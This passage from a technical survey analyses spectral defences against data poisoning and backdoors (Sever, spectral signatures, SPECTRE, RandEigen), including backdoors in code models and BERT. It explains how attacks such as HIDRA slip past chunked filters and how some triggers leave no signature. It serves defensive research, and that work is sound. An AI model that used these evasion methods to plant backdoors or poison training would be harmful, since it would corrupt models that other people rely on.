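The SVD detector works in almost the opposite way to Sever. It scores each point by the length of its component outside the span of the top k singular directions of the raw features, on the assumption that clean data lie mostly within that span. Sever scores gradients by how far they lie along the top singular direction.

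Suppose the data are two-dimensional and the top direction is horizontal. A point at (10, 1) scores 1 under an SVD detector with k = 1 and 100 under the squared-projection rule, while a point at (1, 3) scores 3 and 1 respectively. So if a tight cluster of poison turns the top direction toward itself, its SVD score falls and its squared projection rises. The success of these attacks against the SVD detector is therefore little evidence of how they would fare against Sever.

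Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on Enron emails poisoned with the algorithm by Koh and colleagues, choosing the most harmful attacks from a range of settings. Sever did better than the older defences, although the worst attacks required a third round of filtering. However, Koh and colleagues did not design their algorithm to evade Sever's score, and they suggested attacking Sever directly as future work. The Enron results show that Sever can stop poison that defeats older detectors, but they are weaker evidence that it can stop an attacker who plans around its score.

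### Errors on one chosen input

Sever's theorem concerns the expected loss, which rare inputs barely affect. A backdoor's trigger may never appear in clean data, so a model could have a true gradient of zero, the best result the theorem allows, and still contain a working backdoor.

Attacks on a single input can also shift the average gradient very little. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) studies attacks that make a network misclassify one chosen image. The poisoned training images look normal and have plausible labels. They work because their gradients resemble the gradient the chosen image would produce with the wrong label, so training on them has a similar effect to training on that mislabeled image.

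When the network was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, only about 40 of the 500 poisoned images were responsible for the attack's success. If each of their gradients were five standard deviations from the mean in the same direction, they would move the average by only 0.004 standard deviations. Removing the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence discarded many clean images without eliminating the effective poisons.

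Early in training, the gradients of the effective poisons moved away from those of their own class and became very different from one another. A spectral filter is poorly suited to finding them, because isolated gradients that point in different directions add little variance along any single direction. Yang and colleagues therefore look for sparsely populated regions of gradient space. During training, they repeatedly pick the most central examples of each class, assign every other example to the nearest of these, and drop any central example that has no others assigned to it. This greatly reduced the success of several targeted attacks and lowered accuracy only slightly.

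### Why backdoors show up in representations

Tran and colleagues' defence scores a network's internal representations instead of its gradients, and they call the pattern that backdoors leave there a spectral signature. A trigger very reliably predicts the label the attacker wants, so training tends to make the network amplify it. Poisoned images that share a trigger therefore share a strong component in the later layers, even if they look quite different. This moves their average representation away from that of the clean images with the same label.

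The defence trains a network, scores the representations within each class, removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images and retrains from scratch. In most of the CIFAR-10 tests, it left at most ten of the 250 or 500 poisoned images. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of triggered images, down from 74.2% and close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. The largest misses came mostly from attacks that the first network had learned less well. This fits the explanation, since a weaker backdoor should leave a weaker signature.

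The signature can remain detectable even when the clean images vary more. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets and planted backdoors in it, and the defence removed every poisoned image in the tests they report.

Smaller attacks are harder to detect. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the defence failed on CIFAR-10 when between 64 and 256 images were poisoned, although 125 were enough for the backdoor to work on 63% of triggered images. In this range, the defence removed clean images instead, and the backdoor worked more often after retraining than with no defence. The poisoned images differed from clean ones in a direction where clean representations vary little, so that direction was not the top singular direction. The same failure occurs when honest gradients naturally vary widely in one direction.

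Some backdoors may leave no usable signature. *WaNet* (2021) describes a trigger that slightly warps the whole image. Spectral scores did not separate 5,000 clean images from 1,172 backdoored ones. *WaNet* suggests that older backdoors were detectable because they relied on a few dominant neurons.

### Whitening the representations

Hayase and colleagues tried to recover hidden signatures with SPECTRE, which whitens the data using a robust estimate of the clean representations' covariance. It then scores each image with a version of the weighted average of squared projections that Dong and colleagues introduced. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after the method whitened the data and removed the highest-scoring images under different rules.

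| Attack | Poisoned images | Left by squared length | Left by weighted average | Left by top direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two triggers | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three triggers | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

Whitening therefore also needed a better score. The weighted average matched or beat each of the other rules in every test, because it does not require the signature to lie in a single direction.

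The method also needs more data than is usually available. Robustly estimating a covariance matrix in d dimensions takes on the order of d²/ε² samples. The representations had 4,096 dimensions, so d² alone is about 17 million, but each class had only 5,000 clean images. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the top k singular directions before whitening. If k is too small, SPECTRE may lose the signature, and if k is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable. Even k = 60 could fail completely, so Hayase and colleagues added a procedure that chooses k from the data.

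In its developers' tests, SPECTRE removed backdoors that the original defence missed, but later results are mixed. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that its success varied between datasets and that it could not separate poisoned from clean samples on CIFAR-10. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes SPECTRE as one of the most advanced filters but finds it inadequate against strong attacks with more poisoned images. That paper first uses the consistency of the model's predictions to identify and remove suspicious images, then uses SPECTRE to find harder cases among the rest.

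### Settings for models of code

The performance of spectral signatures also depends heavily on their settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested 28 versions of the defence against nine attacks on a model that summarises code. The attacks used three types of trigger and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Without a defence, all nine succeeded every time.

Earlier work on code models usually added up the projections on ten singular directions and removed 1.5 times the poisoned share. The paper counts this setting as suboptimal in six of the nine cases, although its results show a lower attack success rate with other settings in only five:

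| Trigger | Poisoned share | Success with usual setting | Success with best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Randomly varied | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Randomly varied | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adapted to each program | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

No number of directions worked best at every poisoning rate. With 1% poison, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on average when the defence used ten or more directions, and 97.8% when it used three or fewer. This fits the finding by Hayase and colleagues that small attacks show up outside the top direction. At higher poisoning rates, fewer directions worked slightly better, but the difference was small compared with the variation between tests.

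A defender would struggle to find the best setting. The researchers identified it by retraining the model after applying each version of the defence and measuring the attack's success, which requires knowing the trigger. A common shortcut is to measure the share of poisoned examples removed, but this had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the defence's success. The share of the remaining data that was clean correlated more strongly, at 0.76, but calculating either figure requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

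The paper also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, on data with 1% poison. Increasing the number of directions from 10 to 50 halved the attack's success rate for two triggers, from 100% to 50% for one and from 25% to 12.5% for the other. The attack with the fixed trigger, the simplest of the three, still succeeded every time.

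## Failures and repairs at neural-network scale

Running a spectral filter on a whole neural network takes a lot of memory and computing time. A common shortcut is to split each gradient into short pieces and filter each one separately, but the bias can then grow with the size of the model.

### What large gradients cost

At four bytes per entry, the gradient of a billion-parameter model occupies four gigabytes, and a server that collects updates from 100 participants must handle 400 gigabytes. In central training, the number of gradients is the bigger problem. A small image classifier with 1.7 million parameters and 50,000 training images produces 340 gigabytes of per-sample gradients each time Sever scores them.

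Decomposing the covariance matrix is harder still, because the time for an exact decomposition grows as d³. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that it takes about 150 seconds on one processor core when d is 10,000. At that rate, a network with 320,000 parameters would need about 57 days for one round of filtering, and its covariance matrix would fill 410 gigabytes.

Zhu and colleagues therefore split each layer's parameters into chunks of 1,000 coordinates, filtered each chunk separately, and joined the results. By the same scaling, one chunk takes 0.15 seconds and 320 chunks take 48 seconds. Lee and colleagues measured about 35 seconds per training step with chunks of 1,000 coordinates and 263 seconds with chunks of 5,000.

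### Why chunking gives up the guarantee

The filter on each chunk can leave a small bias. Biases in different chunks are at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem a bias of b in each of c chunks gives a total bias of b√c. That is about 18b for 320 chunks, 41b for the 1,700 chunks of a network with 1.7 million parameters, and 1,000b for a network with a billion parameters.

If 20% of the updates are corrupted and each filter's threshold is 4.5 times the honest variance σ² in its chunk, then by the earlier formula for a tight cluster, the filter in one chunk can miss a bias of about 0.96σ. Over 320 chunks, this adds up to about 17σ. A single filter on the whole vector could detect the corruption much more easily, because the combined shift is about 18 times as long as the shift in one chunk and adds 320 times as much variance. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean have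 the same weakness to a greater degree, because they treat each coordinate separately.

The factor √c is a worst case that applies when honest updates vary no more along directions that cross several chunks than along directions within one. If honest entries in different chunks rise and fall together, the whole vector has a larger honest variance, so a filter on the whole vector needs a higher threshold and chunking loses less by comparison.

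Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the coordinates into K chunks increases the amount of data needed by a factor of √K. But recruiting more participants reduces only the sampling error. If the corrupted share stays at 20%, the corrupted participants can still cause the same bias in every chunk. Choudhary and colleagues point out that setting a separate threshold for each chunk does not help much either, because each threshold still has to exceed the variance of the honest gradients in its chunk.

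### The HIDRA attack

Choudhary and colleagues built an attack called HIDRA to exploit this weakness. Its corrupted updates stay within the variance that each chunk's filter allows, so the filters remove none of them. The researchers trained small convolutional networks with 100 participants, 20 of them corrupted. All participants drew their data from the same distribution, and the server used the same chunk size as Zhu and colleagues. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost under the attack.

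| Dataset | Chunks | Loss when the attacker knows all updates | Loss with partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 320 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,700 | 62 | 26 |

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, worse than random guessing among ten digits. Earlier attacks lowered accuracy by less than five points in the same set-up. Giving the attacker only partial knowledge, limited to the honest updates of the participants it controlled, made little difference on the two simpler datasets but more than halved the damage on CIFAR-10.

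Even with fewer attackers, HIDRA lowered accuracy by more than 70 points on Fashion-MNIST (at 5% corruption) and by just over 20 points on CIFAR-10 (at 10%). The measured bias grew in proportion to √d, which matches the theory almost exactly.

Chunking is only one cause of these losses. The server used the same limit on honest variance, 10⁻⁵, for every chunk, so its filters were looser than necessary where honest updates varied less. The attacker also knew the threshold. Choudhary and colleagues note that HIDRA is not stealthy and that a defence designed for it could recognise it.

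### Is chunking necessary?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational bottleneck is fundamental to robust aggregation. They support this with a reduction, a proof that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another. They construct inputs in which the honest vectors are Gaussian and the corrupted ones lie along two perpendicular directions. On these inputs, the difference between the ordinary average and a robust one identifies the corrupted vectors, and a short calculation then gives the top singular direction. Any aggregator with a dimension-free bias can therefore find that direction with little extra computation.

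The reduction shows only that, on these inputs, robust aggregation is about as hard as finding the top direction. To argue that finding the top direction is itself hard, Choudhary and colleagues rely on the running times of the fastest methods they know of, which are of order d³ for an exact answer and n²d for an approximate one.

Power iteration converges quickly on their own inputs because the second-largest variance is about 1 − ε times the largest. With 20% corruption (ε = 0.2), 40 rounds shrink the error by a factor of about 7,500.

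Chunking was also avoidable in the HIDRA experiments, because the n × n matrix of inner products between updates gives exact scores for the whole vector. With 100 participants and 320,000 parameters, filling this matrix takes about 1.6 billion multiplications, while decomposing 320 chunk covariance matrices takes on the order of 320 billion.

The server need not hold full gradients in memory, because an inner product is a sum over coordinates. It can load 1,000 coordinates at a time, compute the inner products for that chunk and add them to a running total. It then filters once, using the totals. Later rounds can reuse the same inner products, since removing updates changes only the centring.

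For 100 participants and a billion parameters, computing the matrix takes about 5 trillion multiplications. One modern graphics processor can do that in about a second, so reading the 400 gigabytes of updates would probably take longer. For central training, which involves tens of thousands of gradients, the alternatives are power iteration and the fast filter by Dong and colleagues, which Zhu and colleagues also mention. Choudhary and colleagues object that the filter's analysis relies on extra information about the number of corrupted directions.

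Filtering the whole vector instead of chunks would help little, because there would still be too few updates. Suppose honest updates have variance σ² in each of 320,000 directions. With 100 updates, the largest sample variance due to chance alone is about 3,300σ² in the whole vector and 17σ² within a chunk, and the filtering thresholds must be at least that high. A tight cluster of 20% of the updates could then cause a bias of about 29σ with whole-vector filtering and 36σ with chunking.

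The gain is larger if each chunk has its own sources of variation. If honest updates varied in only one direction per chunk, independently across chunks, the same calculation would give about 1.4σ for the whole vector and 10σ for the chunks.

### Scoring random subsets of coordinates

Divide-and-conquer, the 2021 defence by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, avoids large decompositions by sampling coordinates. In each round, the server picks a random subset of coordinates and computes every update's outlier score using only those coordinates. It rejects a fixed number of the highest-scoring updates, based on the assumed number of malicious participants. After the last round, it averages the updates it never rejected, using all their coordinates.

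The server therefore accepts or rejects each update as a whole, whereas a chunked filter can reject an update in one chunk and accept it in the next. Attackers also cannot predict which coordinates the server will check.

However, sampling makes corruption harder to detect. If the server checks 10,000 of 320,000 coordinates, a shift spread evenly over the whole update adds only 1/32 as much variance in the subset as in the full vector. If the shift is confined to ten coordinates, the subset misses all ten 73% of the time. Over five rounds, the chance of missing them every time falls to about 20%, but with more rounds the server can also reject more honest participants. If each round rejected a random 20% of the updates, only a third would survive all five.

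Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested the filter with a single filtering round and 10,000 coordinates. Their results therefore support scoring updates on a random subset of coordinates but do not test the rule that an update has to pass every round. On CIFAR-10, the filter let many malicious updates through only when they were close to the honest ones and did little damage. It also worked when the server contacted only ten of 50 participants per training round. In that setting, the strongest attack reduced one network's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 14.0 for the best earlier rule.

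The defence failed on FEMNIST, where participants' data differ widely. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 7.3% when the attackers knew the honest updates. When they did not, it stayed at or above 73.9%, compared with 66.4% for Krum, the best earlier rule in that test.

Divide-and-conquer also has no worst-case limit on the bias, because it never recomputes the direction after removing updates. Choudhary and colleagues found that they could make the bias as large as they liked on 1,000 coordinates of real gradients with 20% corruption. They report that changing the subset size does not prevent this.

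### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues designed RandEigen (2025) to filter whole updates quickly and without a preset variance threshold. It works as follows:

1. Multiply each update by the same random matrix, which turns its d entries into k = 100 · ln d entries.
2. Find the top singular direction of these shorter vectors by power iteration.
3. Remove each update at random, with a probability equal to its distance from the mean along that direction divided by the largest such distance.
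4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the top variance changes by less than one part in 100,000. Stop earlier after 2nε rounds, or once no more than (1 − 5ε)n updates remain.
5. Average the full-length versions of the remaining updates.

The first step relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection to enough dimensions roughly preserves the distances between points. A long shift shared by many corrupted updates therefore stays long after the projection.

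The table compares RandEigen with chunked filtering when 20% of the participants are corrupted. Lee and colleagues used 20 participants to fine-tune BERT, a 2018 language model with roughly 134 million parameters, to recognise positive and negative sentiment. The other tests used 100 participants and a small image classifier.

| Attack and task | Measure | No defence | Chunked filter | RandEigen |
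|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIDRA, MNIST | Accuracy | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| HIDRA, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| HIDRA, BERT | Accuracy | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |
| Distributed backdoor, MNIST | Attack success | 19.5% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Targeted model poisoning, MNIST | Attack success | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Word-embedding backdoor, BERT | Attack success | 100% | 9.1% | 6.6% |

RandEigen's advantage over the other filter is clearest against the HIDRA attack, while both filters greatly reduced the success of the two backdoor attacks. With no attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by less than two points. It remained effective with up to 33% corruption, but beyond that either accuracy dropped sharply or attacks succeeded as often as with no defence.

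The method also worked in central training on MNIST, where it cut the success rate from 87% to 4.2% for an attack that mimics the gradients of a chosen input, and from 93% to 3.1% for an attack that targets one subgroup of the data. The poisoned gradients in these attacks stood out clearly from the clean ones.

None of these attacks was designed to defeat RandEigen. HIDRA targets filters that use chunks and a known threshold, and RandEigen uses neither. When the server filters the whole vector at once, the small shifts in each chunk add up to a large one. If the corrupted updates are identical and very far from the honest ones, RandEigen removes all of them in the first round, along with about a quarter of the honest ones. A whole-vector filter with an ordinary threshold might also have stopped HIDRA, so the comparison does not show how much the random projection or the new stopping rule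 contributed.

### Where the projection saves time

RandEigen took about 2.5 seconds per aggregation for the image classifier, while chunked filtering took about 37 seconds. Lee and colleagues present RandEigen as the first filter with both a dimension-free bias limit and a running time almost proportional to nd, but Dong and colleagues published a filter with those properties in 2019.

The projection saves less work than one might expect from the logarithmic growth of k. For the image classifier, which has about 262,000 parameters, k is about 1,250, but 100 centred updates span at most 99 dimensions, so 99 coordinates per update would be enough. The projection takes about 25 times as many multiplications as computing the 100 × 100 matrix of inner products, and it takes fewer only when there are more than about 2,500 updates.

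The projection is therefore better suited to central training. For the classifier with 1.7 million parameters and 50,000 training images, it would reduce 340 gigabytes of gradients to less than 0.3 gigabytes. Sever needs only the scores, so the program could project each gradient right after computing it and then discard the original.

The BERT timings are weak evidence of how either method scales, because the server may have filtered only part of each update. BERT has about 500 times as many parameters as the image classifier and the test used a fifth as many participants, yet RandEigen took about 1.7 seconds and chunked filtering still took about 37 seconds. Both methods should have taken much longer if they had processed every parameter.

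### What RandEigen's proof covers

RandEigen's proven bias limit, √20 · (2/ε + 2) · σ, grows as the corruption ε shrinks. The best possible order of error, σ√ε, falls from 0.29σ at ε = 1/12 to 0.10σ at ε = 1%.

The term 2/ε comes from how the proof separates inliers from outliers. Inliers are updates within roughly 9σ/ε of the honest mean in every direction. The proof shows that each round removes, on average, at least as many outliers as inliers, but only while the overall mean is so far off that all the inliers lie on one side of it. Once the mean is back among the inliers, the proof no longer guarantees progress. Sever's proof instead compares squared distances with the honest variance, which gives an error of order σ√ε.

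RandEigen's proven limit on bias is too loose to rule out the damage that chunking causes. With ε = 1/12 and the threshold from the earlier example, a tight cluster could cause a bias of about 10σ over 320 chunks, far below the proven limit of 116σ. Ignoring constants, RandEigen's limit is tighter than the trimmed mean's σ√(εd) only for models with more than about 160,000 parameters when ε is 1/12, or more than about 80 million when ε is 1%.

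The proof's guarantee for the random projection is also weak at the sizes tested. It shows that the projection changes an update's removal probability by less than about 0.11, except with a probability of at most 8/d^0.225. This allows each update a 48% chance of a larger change for the image classifier and a 12% chance for BERT.

The stopping rule is also a problem when there are few participants. If 100 honest updates have Gaussian positions along the top direction, step 3 deletes nearly 30% of them in a single round. The top variance will then rarely stay the same to within one part in 100,000, so the filter has to rely on its minimum size and its cap on rounds to stop. At 20% corruption, the minimum size (1 − 5ε)n is zero and the cap is 40 rounds, which is enough to delete almost every update. Training still reached high accuracy in the experiments, but it is unclear from the published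 rules why enough honest updates survived.

*Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) adopts RandEigen and describes its stopping rule as an equivalent heuristic for the usual variance threshold. The two are not equivalent in general, because a threshold compares the remaining variance with what honest updates should have, while RandEigen's rule compares it only with the variance from the previous filtering round. The variance can settle because the remaining updates are clean or because the last round failed to remove the corruption.

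That paper also treats the server as the adversary, rather than some of the participants as is usual. The server can choose any aggregation rule, and a minority of participants apply watermarks. A spectral filter responds to any strong pattern that a minority of updates share, so it can remove honest participants' watermarks as well as an attacker's poison.
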